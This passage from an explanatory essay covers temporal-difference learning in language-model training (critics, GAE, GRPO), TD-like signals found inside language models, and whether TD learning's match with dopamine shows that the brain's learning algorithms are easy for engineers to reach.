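A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The text supplies the right answer for every prediction, so there is no delayed reward and no need for TD learning. Widrow and Hoff's 1960 pattern classifier was also given the right answer for each example.

Reward is also delayed in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second network is trained to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores more highly. The score comes only at the end of an answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used an actor and a critic, as Barto, Sutton and Anderson had for pole balancing. The actor is the language model,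 and the critic predicts the final score from the unfinished answer.

The usual way to turn the critic's predictions into feedback is generalized advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. The advantage of a step is how much better it turned out than the critic expected:

advantage = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

δ₁ is the TD error at that step, and the others are the errors at later steps. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.5 before an answer begins, 0.7 after its first step and 0.4 after its second. The third step completes a correct answer, which earns 1. With γ = 1, the three errors are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, and the feedback depends on λ:

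| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second | −0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

With λ = 0, the second step gets a penalty because the critic's prediction fell after it. With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, and each step gets the final score minus the prediction made just before it.

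The last column uses no critic. In February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the program compares each score with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, and every token in the right answer gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which GRPO then divides by the spread of the scores. This is cruder than using a critic, because a bad step in a good answer gets as much credit as a good step. But a critic is often as large as the language model, and it is hard to predict from half an answer whether the whole will be right.

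The cruder method worked very well. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, trained with GRPO and no critic, had improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model, also dropped the critic, arguing that it would penalize the model for a wrong turn even when they wanted the model to learn to notice and correct its mistakes.

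Some researchers kept using critics. In April 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported that a method with a critic scored about 60 percent on the same competition, compared with 50 percent for a leading method that had no critic and used the same base model. However, they trained their critic with λ = 1, so it learned from final outcomes, not from its own later predictions. Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so outsiders cannot say how many of the leading models of 2026 were trained with a critic.

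Sutton thinks the field gave up too much. In an April 2025 essay, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience, and that long streams of experience would make value functions important again. In an interview that September, Sutton gave the example of chess, where capturing a piece raises a player's expectation of winning, and that rise can reinforce the move immediately. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a middle position two months later. He expected value functions to make learning more efficient, but said that anything done with them can also be done without them, only more slowly.

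Their disagreement will matter more as tasks get longer, because comparing whole attempts is much less practical when each one takes a week instead of a minute.

### What today's strongest models owe to TD learning

Today's strongest models get their command of language, their factual knowledge and the basis of their programming ability from next-token prediction on a very large scale, which doesn't require a TD error. Their skill at long mathematical and programming problems also owes a lot to reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero made large gains of this kind without a critic.

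TD learning's clearest contribution to chat models was in teaching earlier ones to follow instructions and give answers people liked. InstructGPT and several of its successors used critics and TD errors for this, though methods without a critic can now do much the same job. TD learning has contributed much more directly to programs that play video games or control machines.

Temporal-difference learning has also helped AI indirectly. Sutton and Barto built much of the field that developed these other methods of learning from reward, and DQN persuaded many people that deep networks could learn this way. *Learning to Play* treats the Atari and Go results as the evidence that such training could be stable. This influence was on the field, though, so a model can benefit from it without computing any TD errors.

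### TD-like signals inside language models

Some researchers have found signals resembling TD errors in language models not designed to have them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. They describe the model as trained only to predict the next token. In each round, it chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. Over 30 rounds it often learned the best choices, and Q-learning described its behavior better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards.

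The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into simpler features, then looked for features that rose and fell with the TD errors of a Q-learning program. The best match had a correlation of 0.58. When they switched that feature off, the model scored worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to TD errors did not make the model behave less like a Q-learner.

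This is good evidence that the model uses the feature. However, the model's weights do not change during the game. It adapts by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, whereas dopamine is thought to change the connections between neurons.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) named two kinds of unit after cells in the brain. To find "value neurons", they trained a small network (a probe) to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They then discarded the inputs the probe relied on least and found that fewer than 1 percent of the units were enough for the prediction.

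The model normally solved 75.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Setting the top value units in a single layer to zero, 1 percent of that layer's units, reduced this to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Removing random units left it at 73.4 percent or above. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still be able to do arithmetic, so the fall to 1.2 percent suggests that these units also do something more basic. Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that unusually large activity in the units might explain part of the effect.

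The researchers found the "dopamine neurons" with a second probe, trained to predict how much each step of an answer changed the chance of success. The match was weak, with an average correlation of 0.28 at the best setting they tried. Using the probe to choose among four possible next steps still raised accuracy to an average of 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random. They did not report the effect of removing the dopamine units themselves, but removing value units from earlier layers changed the activity of a dopamine unit, as would happen if the value units fed into it.

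None of this shows that the model learns from these units. A probe can find information whether or not the model uses it. Keeping track of whether its work is going well would help a model solve a problem, and any record of that will contain information about sudden improvements and mistakes. During training, a separate program calculates the corrections to the weights without using the dopamine units. The value units also overlap heavily with those in the same model before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not create them from nothing.

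Neuroscientists also had to find out whether a signal that resembles a prediction error drives learning, and they partly answered the question by using light to trigger dopamine bursts. Researchers could run a similar experiment with Llama's two-choice game. They would raise the TD-like feature just after one of the two choices, leave the points unchanged, and see whether the model makes that choice more often in later rounds.

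## Whether the match shows that brain algorithms are easy for engineers to reach

The argument from TD learning to the brain's other learning methods runs like this:

1. Engineers arrived at TD learning without knowing how the brain learns from reward.
2. The brain learns from reward by TD learning, or by something close to it.
3. TD learning is a fair sample of the learning algorithms that make brains intelligent.
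4. Therefore engineers can probably reach the other algorithms too, without extraordinary effort.

Premises 1 and 2 are each partly true. Engineers borrowed from animal experiments but not from dopamine recordings, and TD errors describe much but not all of phasic dopamine activity. Most of the doubt concerns premise 3.

The argument looks stronger in terms of probability. Suppose engineers can reach either 80 percent of the brain's learning algorithms or only 10 percent, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. Someone then picks one of these algorithms at random and finds that engineers already have it. That result is eight times as likely in the first case, so the probability that engineers can reach most of the algorithms rises from 50 to 89 percent. The figures are invented, but a single match can be strong evidence in this way if the algorithm was picked at random.

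### What finding an algorithm in the brain supports

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known argument from matches of this kind. It argues that finding a known algorithm in the brain is "strong support" for that algorithm's place in a general intelligence. Such a finding can also guide research, because if an algorithm performs worse than engineers hoped but is central to how the brain works, more work on it is probably worthwhile. TD learning is a good example, since it had only one famous success in the 25 years before DQN, which was built at DeepMind, the company Hassabis co-founded.

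Dabney and Kurth-Nelson reasoned the same way when they took the mouse results as a sign that distributional learning was a good direction for AI.

This reasoning is about whether an algorithm is useful, and gives little evidence of how hard the next one will be to find. Hassabis and colleagues are not optimistic about that search, because they assume that there are a vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence and that very few of them work. They therefore recommend studying the one example we have.

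The match supports the idea that learning from prediction errors is useful, but this learning could be necessary for intelligence and still be a small part of it. Mice learn this way, and crickets probably do too, so it cannot be what makes people more intelligent than mice.

### Why separate searches might meet

A well-posed problem often has few good solutions, so two searches that both succeed should tend to end in the same place. Predicting reward is such a problem. Suppose an animal gets one drop of juice every second forever, and γ is 0.9 per second. The value of its situation must satisfy

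V = 1 + 0.9V

and the only number that does is 10. In general, if the policy and the rewards are fixed and γ is below 1, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. Two learners that both predict discounted reward correctly must therefore agree on every value, however they learned it.

The task of predicting reward determines the correct predictions more tightly than it determines how to learn them. A learner could wait for final outcomes, or build a model of the world and calculate the values from it. TD learning is the natural choice only under further conditions, such as when memory is limited and the learner must learn before the outcome is known. Animals face these conditions, and so did programs running on the computers of the 1980s. With far more computing power, DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on final results instead.

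The few-solutions argument can explain why brains and engineers arrived at the same algorithm, but it also doesn't show that the algorithm was easy to find. When a problem has few solutions, successful searches are likely to agree, but a search is also less likely to succeed.

Nor is it certain that the brain is solving the textbook problem. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a long series of posts on how brains learn. One of them, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2022, revised 2024), suggests that value in the brain may be closer to the next reward than to the sum of all future rewards. Leaving out discounting, the two rules move V(current) toward different targets:

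Textbook TD learning: r + V(next)

Byrnes's version: r if a reward or punishment has just arrived, and V(next) if not

Byrnes gives the example of stubbing a toe. The pain sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40, but people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad, as they should if they were adding it up moment by moment. This is weak evidence, and Byrnes expects that neither rule is exactly right. But the two rules give the same result whenever an episode has a single reward at its end, as in a game of Go or a trial in which a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice. The classic recordings therefore fit both rules, and engineers may have found an algorithm closely related to the brain's rather than the same one.

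### What borrowing changes

Sutton and Barto knew much of the research on animal learning when they developed TD learning, so its match with the brain is weaker evidence that engineers had to arrive at the same algorithm. Hassabis and colleagues say that the development of TD methods was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. The case that engineers would naturally arrive at TD learning therefore rests mostly on control theory, where Witten derived the full error term with little influence from animal research.

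Borrowing is a smaller problem for the claim that engineers can reach the brain's algorithms, because engineers can keep borrowing. Hassabis and colleagues list several other cases of it. Recordings from single cells in the visual cortex inspired parts of the design of convolutional networks, which recognize images. The random firing of neurons inspired "dropout", a training method that switches off a random subset of a network's units for each example.

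How far engineers can get by copying behavior depends on how many mechanisms the behavior rules out. Conditioning was unusually easy to copy because experiments with just a metronome, a dog and some food can rule out many learning rules. A child learning a card game from a friend's explanation is just as easy to watch, but thousands of different mechanisms could produce the same behavior. To copy that kind of learning, engineers would probably need to know what happens inside the brain.

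If engineers have to borrow the brain's algorithms, they can reach them only as fast as neuroscientists uncover them, and that may be slow. Adam Marblestone, who has worked since 2016 on theories of how the brain trains itself, discusses Byrnes's ideas in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks that testing those ideas properly would take large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and even then probably more than a few years.

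### Recognition bias

Researchers noticed the match with TD learning because they already knew TD learning, so the probability calculation was wrong to assume that someone picked one of the brain's algorithms at random.

Suppose a brain has ten learning mechanisms and engineers have invented two of them. Neuroscientists compare their recordings with engineers' algorithms and recognize those two. They cannot recognize the other eight, because nobody has described anything like them. Every mechanism they recognize therefore matches an engineer's algorithm, even though engineers have invented only two of the ten. The numbers are illustrative, since no one knows how many learning mechanisms a brain has.

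Recognition bias greatly weakens the evidence from a single match. If engineers can reach each of ten mechanisms with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that they have at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If engineers have an 80 percent chance of finding each of the brain's algorithms, they have almost certainly found at least one. At least one match is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when the algorithms are easy to reach. Starting from even odds, learning of such a match raises the probability that most are within reach to about 61 percent. A match for an algorithm picked at random would raise it to 89 percent.

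Dopamine research has examples of this bias. Schultz's group explained its recordings in other terms until theorists who knew TD learning saw them. Researchers also took the variation among dopamine neurons for measurement error until engineers invented distributional reinforcement learning.

A theory can also lead people to see something that isn't there. Byrnes thinks the brain has many parallel predictors for things such as pain, goosebumps and eating, each with its own dopamine signal. He originally cited Engelhard's recordings of varied dopamine neurons as support. He removed most of that discussion in 2024, after Nathaniel Daw, who had worked on the data, convinced him that the recordings had a different explanation.

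Agüera y Arcas argues that brain regions that learn to predict one another don't need to communicate in "cleanly definable mathematical variables". If he is right, some of the brain's mechanisms may not correspond to any formula an engineer would write down, and comparing recordings with known algorithms would never reveal those mechanisms.

The bias should shrink as engineers invent more algorithms, because finding that none of them fits then becomes more informative. Some dopamine findings already fit the standard algorithms poorly. Ordinary TD learning doesn't predict that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, or that rewards can erase the memory of a cue that has been absent for days. But the action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum follow a rule as old as Widrow and Hoff's. A fairer test would be to list well-established facts about animal learning,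 chosen without regard to any algorithm, and count how many of them engineers' algorithms reproduce.

### What the error signal leaves open

Even a perfect match would cover only one part of a learning system. A learner also has to divide its experience into states, work out which of its many connections to change, and have something that counts as reward.

Byrnes gives an example in which the same TD rule learns much faster when only the representation of states changes. Someone downstairs feels cold, decides to put on a sweater, and takes thirty seconds to walk up and get it. If each tenth of a second is a separate state, the walk has 300 of them. The simplest TD rule moves credit back one state per trip, so the decision at the bottom of the stairs gains value only after about 300 trips. If the state is instead the thought "I'm getting my sweater", which stays the same all the way up, the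 decision gains value on the first trip.

The TD error also does not indicate how each connection in a network should change. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row, with strengths of 2 and −1, so the output is 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2. A positive error means that the output should be higher. Strengthening the first connection to 2.1 lowers the output to −2.1, because the second connection reverses the signal's sign. The first connection has to be weakened instead, but the broadcast error does not contain that information. Engineers solve this with backpropagation, which works backward through a network to calculate how each connection affected the output.

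Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026) says that researchers widely agree that neurons cannot run backpropagation in its standard form. Many groups have proposed substitutes that neurons might be able to run, but nobody has established which of them, if any, the brain uses. Byrnes suggests that the brain partly avoids the problem by mixing its inputs at random into a very large number of cells and training only the next layer of connections. Some of the random mixtures will be useful by luck, and the trained layer can ignore the rest. The fly's Kenyon cells seem to work this way, as do the 50 billion granule cells of the human cerebellum, which make up more than half of the brain's neurons.

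Here engineers have a very good solution that is probably not the brain's. This counts against the idea that engineers and the brain always converge, but it doesn't prevent engineers from building capable AI. Marblestone makes a similar point about today's language models, whose basic design draws little on the brain.

The TD formula also takes the reward r as given. Experimenters supply juice in the laboratory, but in nature something inside the animal has to determine what is rewarding. Marblestone points out that survival and reproduction would be useless as rewards because the signal would come too late for the animal to learn from it. Animals instead have innate rewards for things like warmth, play and company, and the list differs between species. No single list is correct for every animal, so the few-solutions argument gives engineers little reason to expect to arrive at the human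 one.

Some of these rewards depend on things the animal must first learn about. Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. An innate circuit presumably produces the bad feeling, but no such circuit could contain the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that parts of the striatum learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do, and so connect learned ideas to innate reactions. Marblestone finds this promising but says its details are far from validated.

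The TD rule does not explain how people learn from so little experience. Agüera y Arcas says that humans are more powerful learners than the TD algorithm, and that it cannot master advanced board games. The claim about board games seems too strong, because programs trained with TD errors have reached professional level in video games that are at least as complicated. But the point about experience holds for DQN, which needed far more practice than the human tester it was compared with.

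### Which parts of the brain are simple

The TD rule can be written on one line. People tend to find simple algorithms before complicated ones, so the first matches with the brain would probably involve simple rules even if most of the brain's rules were complicated. We would therefore need evidence about the rest of the brain, beyond this match, to tell whether TD learning is typical of the brain's algorithms.

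Byrnes thinks the rules are mostly simple. *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It produces nothing useful at first and learns everything it can do. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate reactions and supplies the rewards.

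Byrnes expects the learning algorithms to be simple because they have to work on anything an animal might meet, so they can rely only on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things. Human brains also worked out quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with, and he finds it easier to imagine a simple, general algorithm doing this than a complicated one fitted to ancestral life. Most of an adult brain's complexity would then be in what it has learned, as in an artificial neural network, where a short training program produces millions of connections that nobody designed.

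Byrnes admits that the wiring plan could be fairly complicated, since one study distinguishes 180 areas of the cortex. But he expects engineers to "crib the answers" from neuroscience and thinks they could leave some areas out. For example, people can live independently and hold a job without a cerebellum. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he adds that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it completely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

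Counts of cell types give this picture some independent support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a small set of cell types many times, although neuroscientists once expected the cortex, as the seat of higher thought, to contain perhaps 1,000 types of neuron. Chen and Macosko conclude that learning regions grow by adding copies of existing cell types, while steering regions grow by adding new types, each for a particular job. One such job is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, with adjustments for breathing.

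The atlases are good evidence that the cortex has few kinds of parts, but weaker evidence that it runs a simple algorithm. A computer chip also consists of a few kinds of parts repeated billions of times, and it can run very complex programs. Chen and Macosko's interpretation also isn't independent of Byrnes's, since both use the same division into learning and steering.

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, they include most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, meaning that an animal is born with much of the learning already done. A reader of Byrnes's post asked why evolution wouldn't give the visual cortex a head start on detecting edges, since edges have been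 around for as long as eyes. Byrnes replied that random mixing of the inputs would make such a head start impossible. The reader answered that the mixing matters little in the sensory areas, because neighboring cells there respond to similar things.

If the critics are right, much of human ability depends on innate structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and a one-line rule like TD learning reveals little about that structure.

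Byrnes, who is more open about his mistakes than most, has changed parts of his account since 2022. He first wrote that the whole telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, learns from scratch. In July 2024 he excluded the pallidum, one of its three main parts, and the thalamus, which lies outside it but which he had also counted. His estimate of the share of the brain that learns from scratch fell from 96 percent to "more than 90 percent". In the same month he replaced much of the anatomy in his post on TD learning, saying that he had been "really confused about lots of things" in 2022. These corrections concern where things happen more than whether the algorithms are simple, but they are a reason for caution about anyone's detailed map of the brain's algorithms.

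Marblestone divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two and barely explored the third. If he is right, the match with TD learning, which is a learning rule, comes from a part of the problem that is already mostly solved, and it gives no reason to think the brain's training signals will be as easy to reach.

Byrnes and Marblestone both expect the brain's innate rewards to be complicated, so the difficulty for engineers depends on how many of them an intelligent machine needs. Byrnes guesses that a curiosity drive and a tendency to pay attention to people and language might be enough, and that a competent researcher might get these right in a few tries. He points out that some people lack the usual social instincts but still understand the world well. But he says the circuits behind kindness and guilt could be "a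 frightfully complicated mess". If he is right, engineers could build a capable brain-like machine well before they learned how to give it humane motives.

Byrnes says that researchers might understand the learning part of the brain well enough in 5, 20 or 100 years. He estimates that brain-like superintelligent AI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could be more or less. He bases these estimates on his picture of the whole brain, not on the match with TD learning.

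Agüera y Arcas also sees a common principle behind much of the brain, but expects it to be less tidy. In Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter from his book, he calls it old-fashioned to picture the cortex as separate blocks for vision, hearing and movement. He argues that regions everywhere learn to predict the world and one another. He treats TD learning as an elegant simplification of one result of this learning, and "neither a complete nor an exact" description of the brain. If he is right, an engineer could use the brain's general principle without having reproduced any of its particular algorithms.

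### What the existence of brains shows

An older argument that AI is easy to build doesn't mention TD learning. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it, and he argued that brains produced by blind evolution likewise show that engineers should be able to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break this argument into steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was not extremely hard for evolution. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers, and they will probably manage it before long.

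The problem is in the first inference, because our existence may tell us very little about how hard we were to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every intelligent species that asks how it came about will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, since nobody exists to ask on the planets where it failed. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

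How much our own existence tells us about the difficulty of evolving intelligence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent species that evolved. All of these observers find that evolution succeeded, whether it was easy or hard, so the observation favors neither possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favor theories on which more observers like them exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion with almost no evidence.

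Under the self-sampling assumption, traits that intelligence did not require are more informative than traits it did. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, and both seem equally likely at first. Our ancestors didn't need echolocation, so nothing guaranteed that we would find it on Earth. Finding it in bats makes the 100 percent figure 100 times as likely as the 1 percent figure.

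If intelligence requires TD learning, every intelligent species will have it in its brain, however unlikely it was to evolve. But a species can be intelligent without its engineers inventing TD learning. If Witten, Sutton and the others had failed, we would still be here to notice, just as we would if echolocation had never evolved. The selection effect that hides how hard brains are to evolve therefore does not hide how hard this algorithm is to engineer.

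Shulman and Bostrom say that inferring what engineers can achieve from what evolution achieved requires some optimism about engineers, and that the evidence for this optimism must come from outside the evolutionary argument. They do not discuss TD learning, but it is a small piece of such evidence. Researchers found it with mathematics, small programs and some psychology, without having to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest computer of the time could do about 10¹⁶.

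The engineers' discovery of TD learning does not fully avoid the selection effect, because some of them borrowed from animals. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet both lines developed good memories and the use of tools. This suggests that getting from a worm's nervous system to fairly advanced intelligence is not extremely hard. But both lines may have inherited some extraordinary luck from the worm. Shulman suggests in a set of slides that its brain plan may have been unusually easy to extend, and that observers exist only because it was. Similarly, if evolution needed great luck to produce TD learning, Sutton and Barto benefited from that luck when they read about conditioned rabbits. Witten borrowed much less from animals, so his work is better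 evidence that the algorithm is easy to find.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an animal's learning method may be hard to build on, even if it works well. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody could turn one into a general intelligence by improving it. TD learning might have the same limitation, and its match with dopamine doesn't show whether it does.

The timing of evolution provides better evidence about the distance from animal to human intelligence. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Roughly 80 percent of Earth's habitable period has passed, so if intelligence required seven hard steps, only about 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the planets that produced it would have done so this early. It is therefore unlikely that intelligence required many more than seven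 hard steps.

The same model spreads the hard steps over the whole history of life, so it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Chen and Macosko report that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's over that period, mainly by adding more cells of existing kinds. Together, these findings suggest that the last stretch to human intelligence required few new inventions. The match with TD learning can't show this, because mice have dopamine reward prediction errors too. However, the model still allows one hard step in that period and doesn't limit how hard it was.
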